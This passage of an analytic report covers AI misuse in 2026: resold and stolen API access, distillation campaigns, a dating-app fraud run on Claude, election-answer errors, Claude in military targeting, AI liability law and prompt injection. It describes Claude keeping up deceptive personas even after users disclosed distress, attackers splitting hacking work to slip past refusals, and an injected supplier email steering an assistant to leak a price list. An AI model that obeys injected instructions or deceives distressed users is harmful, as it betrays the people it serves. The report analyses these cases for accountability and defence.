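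Outside researchers can sometimes correct a company's assessment. In October 2024 OpenAI rated an influence operation Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with websites in the UK. OpenAI (2025) later acknowledged that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and independent researchers had shown these partnerships were probably fictional. The researchers could check the partnerships because the evidence was public. They can't check Anthropic's account of what the Russian group told Claude to do in the same way, because only Anthropic and the group have the conversations.

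Providers may also observe less of the misuse as people find it easier to run capable models themselves. One user in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research, built software for planning attacks on air defences, including targets in Taiwan. The user worked with Claude and also ran another model on a private network, where Anthropic couldn't observe it directly. Banning such a user stops the misuse of Claude but may leave the provider unable to see what the user does next. If more attackers switch to models on their own machines, providers could report fewer cases even while misuse grows.

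## Stolen keys, resold access and copied models

To use a hosted model without permission, a person needs someone else's access, and an API key is the simplest kind to steal. Software sends the key with each request, without a password or second login check, so a thief who copies it can usually use the model from anywhere until someone cancels the key.

### Why a key is worth stealing

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the thefts partly to price. The best models are expensive, and many providers set no limit on use because they don't want to interrupt a customer's work. They charge for usage afterward, so the victim may not notice the theft until the thief has run up a large bill.

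Thieves find keys in code that developers published by mistake, or collect them with phishing emails and password-stealing malware. Some plant malicious software packages that spread into whatever the developer builds next and gather keys from every machine they reach. A stolen developer account is more useful than a key, because the thief can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

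Some thieves steal keys to use the model themselves. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters who stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of them also used it to keep building an online shop for stolen payment cards. A stolen key hides the user's identity, and the account may have years of harmless use that make it look trustworthy.

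Others just want to hurt the victim. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has found attackers generating AI activity to increase a company's bill, which CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". But the steadiest demand probably comes from people who want a good model but can't buy it or don't want to pay full price.

### The resale market

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but developers there can reach it through a "transfer station", a server abroad that forwards their requests under someone else's account and returns the answers. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found these services advertising openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Buyers typically pay one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. They can pay through WeChat or Alipay, and don't need a foreign bank card or a VPN.

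Several businesses supply a transfer station. One registers accounts in bulk, and another rents out foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks. The station pools the accounts, spreads requests across them and replaces any that the provider closes. Because different people run each part, a station's suppliers and customers can find each other again after a provider shuts it down.

Qian lists several ways to sell tokens below cost. Operators collect the free credit for new accounts, exploit educational discounts, or divide a $200 monthly subscription among several users. They can also use stolen cards and keys. Unit 42 thinks many operators rely on stolen credentials, but it sees this market mostly through victims of theft and sells products to prevent such theft. Nobody seems to know what share of resold access is stolen.

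In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Sellers responded with forged documents and deepfakes, and Qian reports that agents also travel to poorer countries to recruit real people to pass the checks. Her account of the recruiting relies partly on informal conversations, but the market for Worldcoin identities is a documented precedent. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30. People who sell their face scans this way may later find them linked to fraudulent bank accounts.

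Resale also undermines the monitoring that providers use to catch misuse. A station may spread one criminal's requests over dozens of accounts and mix them with those of honest customers. The provider sees the station's internet address instead of the user's. According to Anthropic, the account that drafted the smallpox-family grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning the account inconvenienced all of these customers without revealing who they were.

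Buyers of resold access often don't get the model they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers and tested three of them in depth. They checked 24 connections, each sold as access to a particular model, by comparing the answers with that model's known response patterns, and 11 failed the check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

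Researchers had used the 17 services in 187 academic papers. This matters especially for safety research, because a paper that reports a jailbreak of GPT-5 may have tested a different model. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the resellers' answers were sometimes nearly twice as harmful as the official model's and sometimes less harmful.

### Who gets the bill

When a thief sells a company's key to a transfer station, the company's account may suddenly serve thousands of strangers. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Victims are very unlikely to get the money back, and a small firm could go bankrupt.

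The same company may then lose its access. The provider sees a flood of requests, some perhaps dangerous, all carrying the company's key. Blocking the key is sensible, but it also disables whatever the company built on the model. If someone stole an airline's key, the airline's booking assistant could stop working, and the airline could have to persuade the provider that it was the victim.

Customers can reduce the risk by setting spending limits, using keys that expire quickly, and restricting keys to their own network where the provider allows it. These precautions cost little compared with the possible bill from a stolen key. But thousands of companies would each have to take them, and a reseller can operate with keys stolen from only a few that haven't.

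### When distillation is illicit

AI companies may want to train on a model's answers as well as use its services. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights to do this.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes generating training data with other models as perhaps the most useful everyday way to improve a model. Providers' terms have long banned customers from using a model's answers to build competing models. American academics and small developers used to worry about this rule, but providers took no action against them.

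Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission, and says that fraud usually makes such campaigns possible. Under this definition, illicit distillation uses the same training method as legitimate distillation but differs in its scale, secrecy and lack of permission. A provider therefore can't recognise it from a single question about a programming problem.

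Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime, which it says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. In May, Qian had described transfer stations' sale of such transcripts as widely rumoured but unverified. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

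### The Alibaba campaign

Anthropic's largest case concerns Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges focused on software engineering and long tasks in which the model uses tools. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of Qwen.

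At the peak, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860

That is one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, which is a lot for a person chatting but not for software. A coding agent sends a new request at nearly every step of a task, so a programmer running a few agents could reach 860 in a working day, and a busy customer-service application could pass it by early morning. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many paying customers.

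Campaigns can also use far fewer exchanges per account. In an earlier letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts (reported in Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The table compares the averages for three companies, assuming every account was active every day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
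|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Accounts that lasted only a few days must have been used more heavily than these averages. Still, six or even 26 exchanges a day looks like light personal use. A company can stay under almost any per-account limit by buying accounts in bulk.

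Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong together, and tries to trace them to one organisation before acting against the whole group. It also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract training data. These measures have only partly worked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

The Moonshot requests in the table came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded them to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model and saved at least some of them for training. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. If Anthropic is right, that customer unknowingly sent the data to an American company.

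### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes an expert who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The expert used to be dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the article appeared.

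One Moonshot employee responded in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The employee joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The employee left out Fable's first release on 9 June, before the government order took it offline. But Fable was available for less than three weeks in total before K3 launched, so it can't have contributed much to the early stages of K3's training. The joke also doesn't address the claim that Moonshot had been distilling older Claude models for months.

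On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six responded to requests for comment. The advisory makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, though some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the American companies.

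China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to distillation itself, but the statement, as Xinhua reported it, didn't address the fake accounts.

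American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain about copying. Artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. Several of the experts Shen quotes say that a model's answers aren't copyrighted, so copying them isn't theft of intellectual property. The providers also have a financial interest in stopping cheap imitations, which take their customers. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was asking the US government for protection, when export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation.

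These criticisms weaken the providers' claim to own what their models write, but using stolen cards and other people's keys would be wrong even if everyone were free to train on Claude's answers.

### How much ability the copies gain

Nobody outside the accused companies can measure how much they gained from Claude's answers. The best test would be to train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results, but only Alibaba could do this for Qwen.

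Interconnects made a rough estimate from Anthropic's February figures. It judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax had about 16 million between them, which would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, Olmo 3, an openly published model, used 20 billion tokens at one stage of its post-training. Interconnects concluded that this much data could help noticeably but was probably not crucial to the Chinese companies' success.

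At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, so the February conclusion may be too low for Alibaba. But quantity is a crude measure, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes the student model worse.

Distillation also has a technical limit. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A rival's answers can't replace this stage, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher whose company, Zyphra, also distils, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come afterwards. But a rival's model can still help by grading the attempts, and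 Anthropic says Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers.

Anthropic gives a higher estimate of how much distillation helps. It says its own research found significant gains in areas such as coding from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. However, it published no figures for this in the September report, and it has an interest in the answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes a reasonable middle position, arguing that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a company catch up and can't by itself put it in the lead. Catching up may be enough to create a safety risk, since a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

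### What copying does to access controls

Structured access depends on the provider keeping the only copy of the model. Distillation gets around this without anyone stealing the weights, because it trains a new model, called the student, on the original model's answers. The provider's classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on its own servers, so the student acquires none of them. The student might learn to refuse some requests if the answers include refusals, but its developer can delete those examples before training.

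The developer can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, as Chinese companies often do, anyone can try to remove those safeguards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026) found Chinese research that uses distilled models, or proposes to use them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Anthropic can ban a user who asks Claude for that kind of help, but it can't ban anyone from using Qwen or withdraw the versions of Qwen that it says learned from Claude.

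Tighter access seems to make copying harder. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable but gave up because of the safeguards. It went on collecting such answers from an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

Blocking dangerous subjects may not be enough either. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers it is trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. If that is right, the split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 offers less protection, because a company could gain some of the abilities Anthropic restricts in Mythos by training its own model on Fable's answers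 to thousands of permitted questions about mathematics and programming.

Providers could respond by closing their APIs and offering only their own applications. Interconnects doubts that any leading company will, because too many customers depend on the API. The US advisory suggests the less drastic measure of giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This could spoil a campaign's training data, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital or an engineering firm might act on those answers, whereas a customer who was blocked could appeal.

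## Who answers for an application built on someone else's model

When an airline's assistant tells a passenger something false, both the airline and the company that trained the model have shaped the answer. Each has information the other would need to judge whether the assistant is safe.

### What each company knows

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a change in how companies build AI. A bank that wanted to predict which loans would fail used to train a model for that one job, so checking the model and checking its use were nearly the same task. A foundation model's risks depend on what people use it for. An occasional invented detail hardly matters in a summary of a film review but could be serious in a summary of a contract.

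The deployer knows how it will use the model, but Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM point out that a company licensing a model often gets few details of how the developer built it or tested it for risks, and that developers usually keep their training data secret. The airline can read the provider's published reports and try its own test questions, but it can't inspect the weights and will test only for failures it has thought of.

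The provider may have run thousands of tests on the model, and on an ordinary API account it can see the system prompt and the messages. But it can't see the web page around the answer, what the deployer charges for it, whether a person checks the answer before acting on it, or what happens afterwards. If the deployer uses a cloud reseller or has a zero-retention agreement, the provider may not be able to see the messages either.

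### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a provider can't fix this by building a safer model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only tell the reader that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

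They apply the same reasoning to disinformation, citing research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because developers have little reason to look hard. A developer that discovers a form of hacking it can't prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model capable of that hacking.

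Their claim has limits that the title leaves out. They agree that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also think the argument is weaker for accidents and for prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page acts as instructions to the model.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) accepted many of their points but objected to the blanket statement. He replied that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Somebody has to work out which is best in each case.

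Later evidence supports each essay on different points. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy restricted goods through China and Hong Kong. His requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists each looked mundane. An Iranian group building phishing pages and malware was refused on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but had more success after splitting the work into smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development. No amount of refusal training would reliably distinguish those pieces from honest work.

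However, in the phishing example, the model writes the email and somebody else does the rest. The Russian espionage group described earlier also had Claude set up the phishing sites and carry out parts of the break-ins. An agent that registers the fake domain and collects the stolen passwords has most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model would lack. Their argument is therefore weaker for an agent doing a whole job than for a chatbot doing one piece of it, unless the attacker divides the job among several accounts.

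Biology is a harder case for O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a model would have to refuse any bioengineering question to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic's launch filter for Fable 5 came fairly close to that. Blocking at the model level was possible, but much of the burden fell on ordinary biologists.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers dealt with a similar division long before language models. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" safety to mean assessing a model's general abilities, such as whether it could escape human control or help somebody make a weapon. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which examines a finished system in the place where people will use it.

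Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, and the best protection may be a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. An engineer who tested only the robot's general abilities could miss both risks.

Downstream engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, and work back to the faults that could produce it. They then add protections so that no single fault is enough. They set out the result in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. (Anthropic's alerts to customers have the same name but are unrelated.)

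Standards for cars allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult even for an electric motor, because a carmaker might put one at each wheel or just one on the rear axle, and the engineers have to consider every arrangement. The provider of a foundation model would have to consider every application anyone might build on it.

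Acceptable failure rates also differ greatly between the two fields. An aircraft engineer may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while the jailbreaks in the tests that McDermid and colleagues examined had success rates in the tens of percent. They don't conclude that the models were unacceptable, because the same failure can be trivial in one application and deadly in another.

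They propose combining the two kinds of work. A provider would describe the general ways its model fails, and the deployer would work out what each failure could do in its own application. For instance, a model may do worse when conditions differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ dangerously from French ones, and an airline would ask whether its assistant might quote last year's refund policy.

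This is sensible, but it needs a provider that discloses its model's failures, a deployer that is trying to prevent harm, and a regulator with some grasp of both. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Britain's coastguard agency, which would be responsible for AI that plans a ship's voyage but has neither the legal powers nor the staff to assess the general-purpose model underneath.

### A dating service with three bots for every person

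In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio, which it labels GTG-15001, was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. The studio told its customers that everyone on the apps was human.

The studio also recruited real people and mixed them into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These recruits did what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following customers back on social media, which made the whole service look authentic. Customers got a limited number of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins.

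Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 for each customer:

2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 94

Anthropic reports that the system prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no exchange showed the deception or the payments. People do knowingly pay to talk to fictional characters, but these apps lied to users on their own pages, which Claude could not see. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for the human workers and a third model to make profile pictures, so the providers of those models probably saw even less.

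This case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument almost perfectly, except for two details in the system prompt. It instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. An honest companion app might want its characters to stay in role, but it has little reason to hide from customers that the characters are software, so the first instruction was at least a clue to deception.

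In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when customers disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still answered in character. Training it to drop the persona at that point would protect customers whether or not Anthropic discovered the fraud.

Apple and Google were better placed to see the false advertising, so the studio deceived them too. It built a separate interface that appeared only during app store review, and it varied its apps' code so that automatic checks wouldn't link them. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared details with Apple, Google and the other AI providers. The studio had bought access through resellers and spread it across throwaway accounts, so the bans alone may not have stopped it for long.

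### The same model with and without its election safeguards

The dating studio hid what it was doing. A deployer acting in good faith can also cause harm if it assumes that the safeguards in the provider's own app come with the model.

In October 2026 a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting in the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged 7% or 8%.

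Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. If that is right, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's poor score. But Anthropic's reply is still revealing, because developers use that interface to build products for other people.

An app that another company builds on a provider's model may lack features that voters get in the provider's own app. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps and notes that they don't apply to the API. Claude can look up a current deadline only if the developer turns on web search; otherwise it relies on training data that may be a year old. Links to official voting information are also usually features of the app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with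 the nonprofit Democracy Works to display voting locations and registration rules when people ask about them. If a local newspaper builds a voter guide on the same model, its readers get such features only if the newspaper adds them.

The same dispute took place in 2024, when AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral through a custom-built portal and found that most of them were often wrong. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that, soon after the test, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that would send people asking Claude about elections to a voting-information site. The pop-up was part of the chat app, so it did not correct Claude's answers outside it.

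Meta responded more bluntly. Fortune (2024) quoted a spokesman who called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't reflect how people normally use a chatbot. He said developers using the API should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. His objection is fair if the aim is to compare consumer apps. But if Meta expected developers to add the missing safeguards, it needed to know whether its guide told them to.

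Test scores also depend heavily on what counts as a bad answer. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) described a different study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers will tend to produce a higher figure than counting only wrong ones.

Nobody knows how many voters these errors affect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. Anthropic expected that share to rise before election day. About one in 10,000 involved asking Claude whom or what to vote for. These figures cover only Anthropic's own app, so they exclude voters who ask a newspaper's assistant and any wrong answers it gives them.

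### Claude inside a military targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. The US military was choosing targets with help from Maven, a platform built by the data company Palantir and reportedly running Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said this kind of use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision.

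Both statements can be true, because Anthropic can judge from a contract whether a category of use is permitted but would need records to learn what Claude did on a particular day. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon had announced in November 2024 that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's software, on servers cleared for secret information. A provider is unlikely to receive its usual records of requests from such a system, so the monitoring described earlier may have been unavailable for the use with the highest stakes.

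The human decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because whether a person can catch an error depends on how long they have and what they can check, and the model's provider controls neither. Stan reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though many officers could have worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war.

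According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If the intelligence was outdated, Palantir's statement may be correct but leave much unresolved. Software can process an old record exactly as designed and still present a school as a military building. Downstream engineers call this a problem with the intended function, because the system is dangerous even though nothing has broken. To find the problem, an investigator would need the model's output, Palantir's display, the age of the data and the officers' decisions, and only the military is likely to have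 all four.

By October the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI, and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). That would suggest that Claude was interchangeable and that the platform around it mattered more. But Sankar has a commercial reason to say that his product doesn't depend on any one supplier.

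### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility by role. A "provider" can be the developer of a model or a company that launches an AI system under its own name. An airline that builds its own branded assistant on an OpenAI model can therefore be the provider of the assistant, while OpenAI is the provider of the model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer that screens job applicants with a tool it bought.

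| Role under the Act | Main duties | Threshold and date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data | Roughly 10²³ training operations or more; since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; same dates |
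| Downstream modifier | The model provider's duties, but only for its own changes | Further training that uses more than a third of the original computing power |
| Provider of an AI system that talks to people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it, report serious incidents | Originally August 2026; EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone most of these rules to December 2027 |

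Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires a model's provider to explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for companies that build on it to meet their own obligations. It does much less to inform the provider, since no general rule requires those companies to tell it what they are using the model for.

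The threshold for modifiers measures computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to cross the threshold, far more than most companies use to adapt one. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that did it would usually stay below the threshold. If the original provider had published the weights, it might never find out.

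### Who has to report an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

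New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law requires an ordinary deployer to report anything, even though a deployer will often be the first to learn that someone has been hurt. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and in certain specified ways. It also includes some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or a model deceives its developer. These rules suit events such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted biological attack, and were never meant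 to cover bad advice.

### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Courts mostly rely on older law for everyday harms. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline did not give bereavement refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

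In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

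The decision doesn't bind other courts or identify the software behind the chatbot. But its reasoning should apply easily to an assistant built on a foundation model, because it depends on who published the answer, not how a computer produced it. A company that chooses to offer its customers a chatbot is also best placed to check the chatbot's answers against company policy.

The chatbot's supplier wasn't part of the case. A deployer that loses such a claim may want its model provider to share the cost, but standard business terms usually disclaim the accuracy of answers and cap the provider's liability, often at a year's fees. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a small travel agency will probably have to accept the standard ones and bear the loss.

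### Harms that nobody has to answer for

Holding the deployer liable does little to help victims if nobody can find the deployer. Since 2019, California has banned companies from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, and the dating apps closely fit that description. But the studio was in China and operated through disposable accounts. Its customers could identify a brand name and perhaps a payment company, but could not know that the messages came from Claude. Anthropic had the money and the records but had not made the false promise. The fraud, committed against 25,000 people, also falls well outside the incidents that SB 53 requires a developer to report.

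Some harms involve no loss that a court would measure. Moffatt could show how much he had overpaid, but a voter who misses a registration deadline because of an outdated answer loses something important without a sum of money to claim, and may never discover the mistake. The newspaper that ran the assistant can blame the model, and the provider can reply that its own app would have displayed the official information. Both arguments have some merit if the provider never told the newspaper about that difference.

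Military use largely falls outside these rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The families in Minab have almost nowhere to raise the question of whether Anthropic or Palantir bears some responsibility, and the answer depends on an investigation by the military that carried out the strike.

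New EU product liability rules will narrow one of the gaps for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that a product was defective if a company refuses, which would help somebody who can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the application. The rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so an overpriced air ticket or a missed vote wouldn't qualify.

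Even someone with a good claim needs a record of what the assistant wrote, such as the screenshot Moffatt had taken. A provider with a zero-retention agreement may have deleted the conversation within moments, and the deployer of an ordinary customer-service chatbot may have no duty to keep a copy.

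## Enterprise assistants that read company data and take actions

Companies now connect assistants to their email, documents, databases and code, so a mistake can leak a contract or delete a customer list, not just mislead a customer as Air Canada's chatbot did. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's messages and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

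### One task, step by step

Suppose a project manager at a construction company asks an assistant to find out when the windows for a school will arrive and to email the client a new completion date.

1. The assistant's software searches her mailbox and the company's shared files for relevant passages. It finds the window supplier's latest email, the building schedule and part of the contract.
2. The software places these passages in the same text as the system prompt and her request. It may label where each one starts, but the model receives a single long string of tokens.
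3. The model picks a tool. Its output is an instruction to send an email, with a recipient and a message.
4. The software carries out the instruction with the project manager's permissions, so the email goes out under her name.

The supplier, an outsider, wrote part of the text that the model used to decide what to do. If the supplier also asks in the email for the assistant to attach the building company's price list, the model may treat that as part of the job. This is called prompt injection, and its victim is the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to defeat the safeguards.

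Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that nobody can reliably separate the two in ordinary language. The model has to read the supplier's email to find the delivery date, and legitimate business email is also full of instructions.

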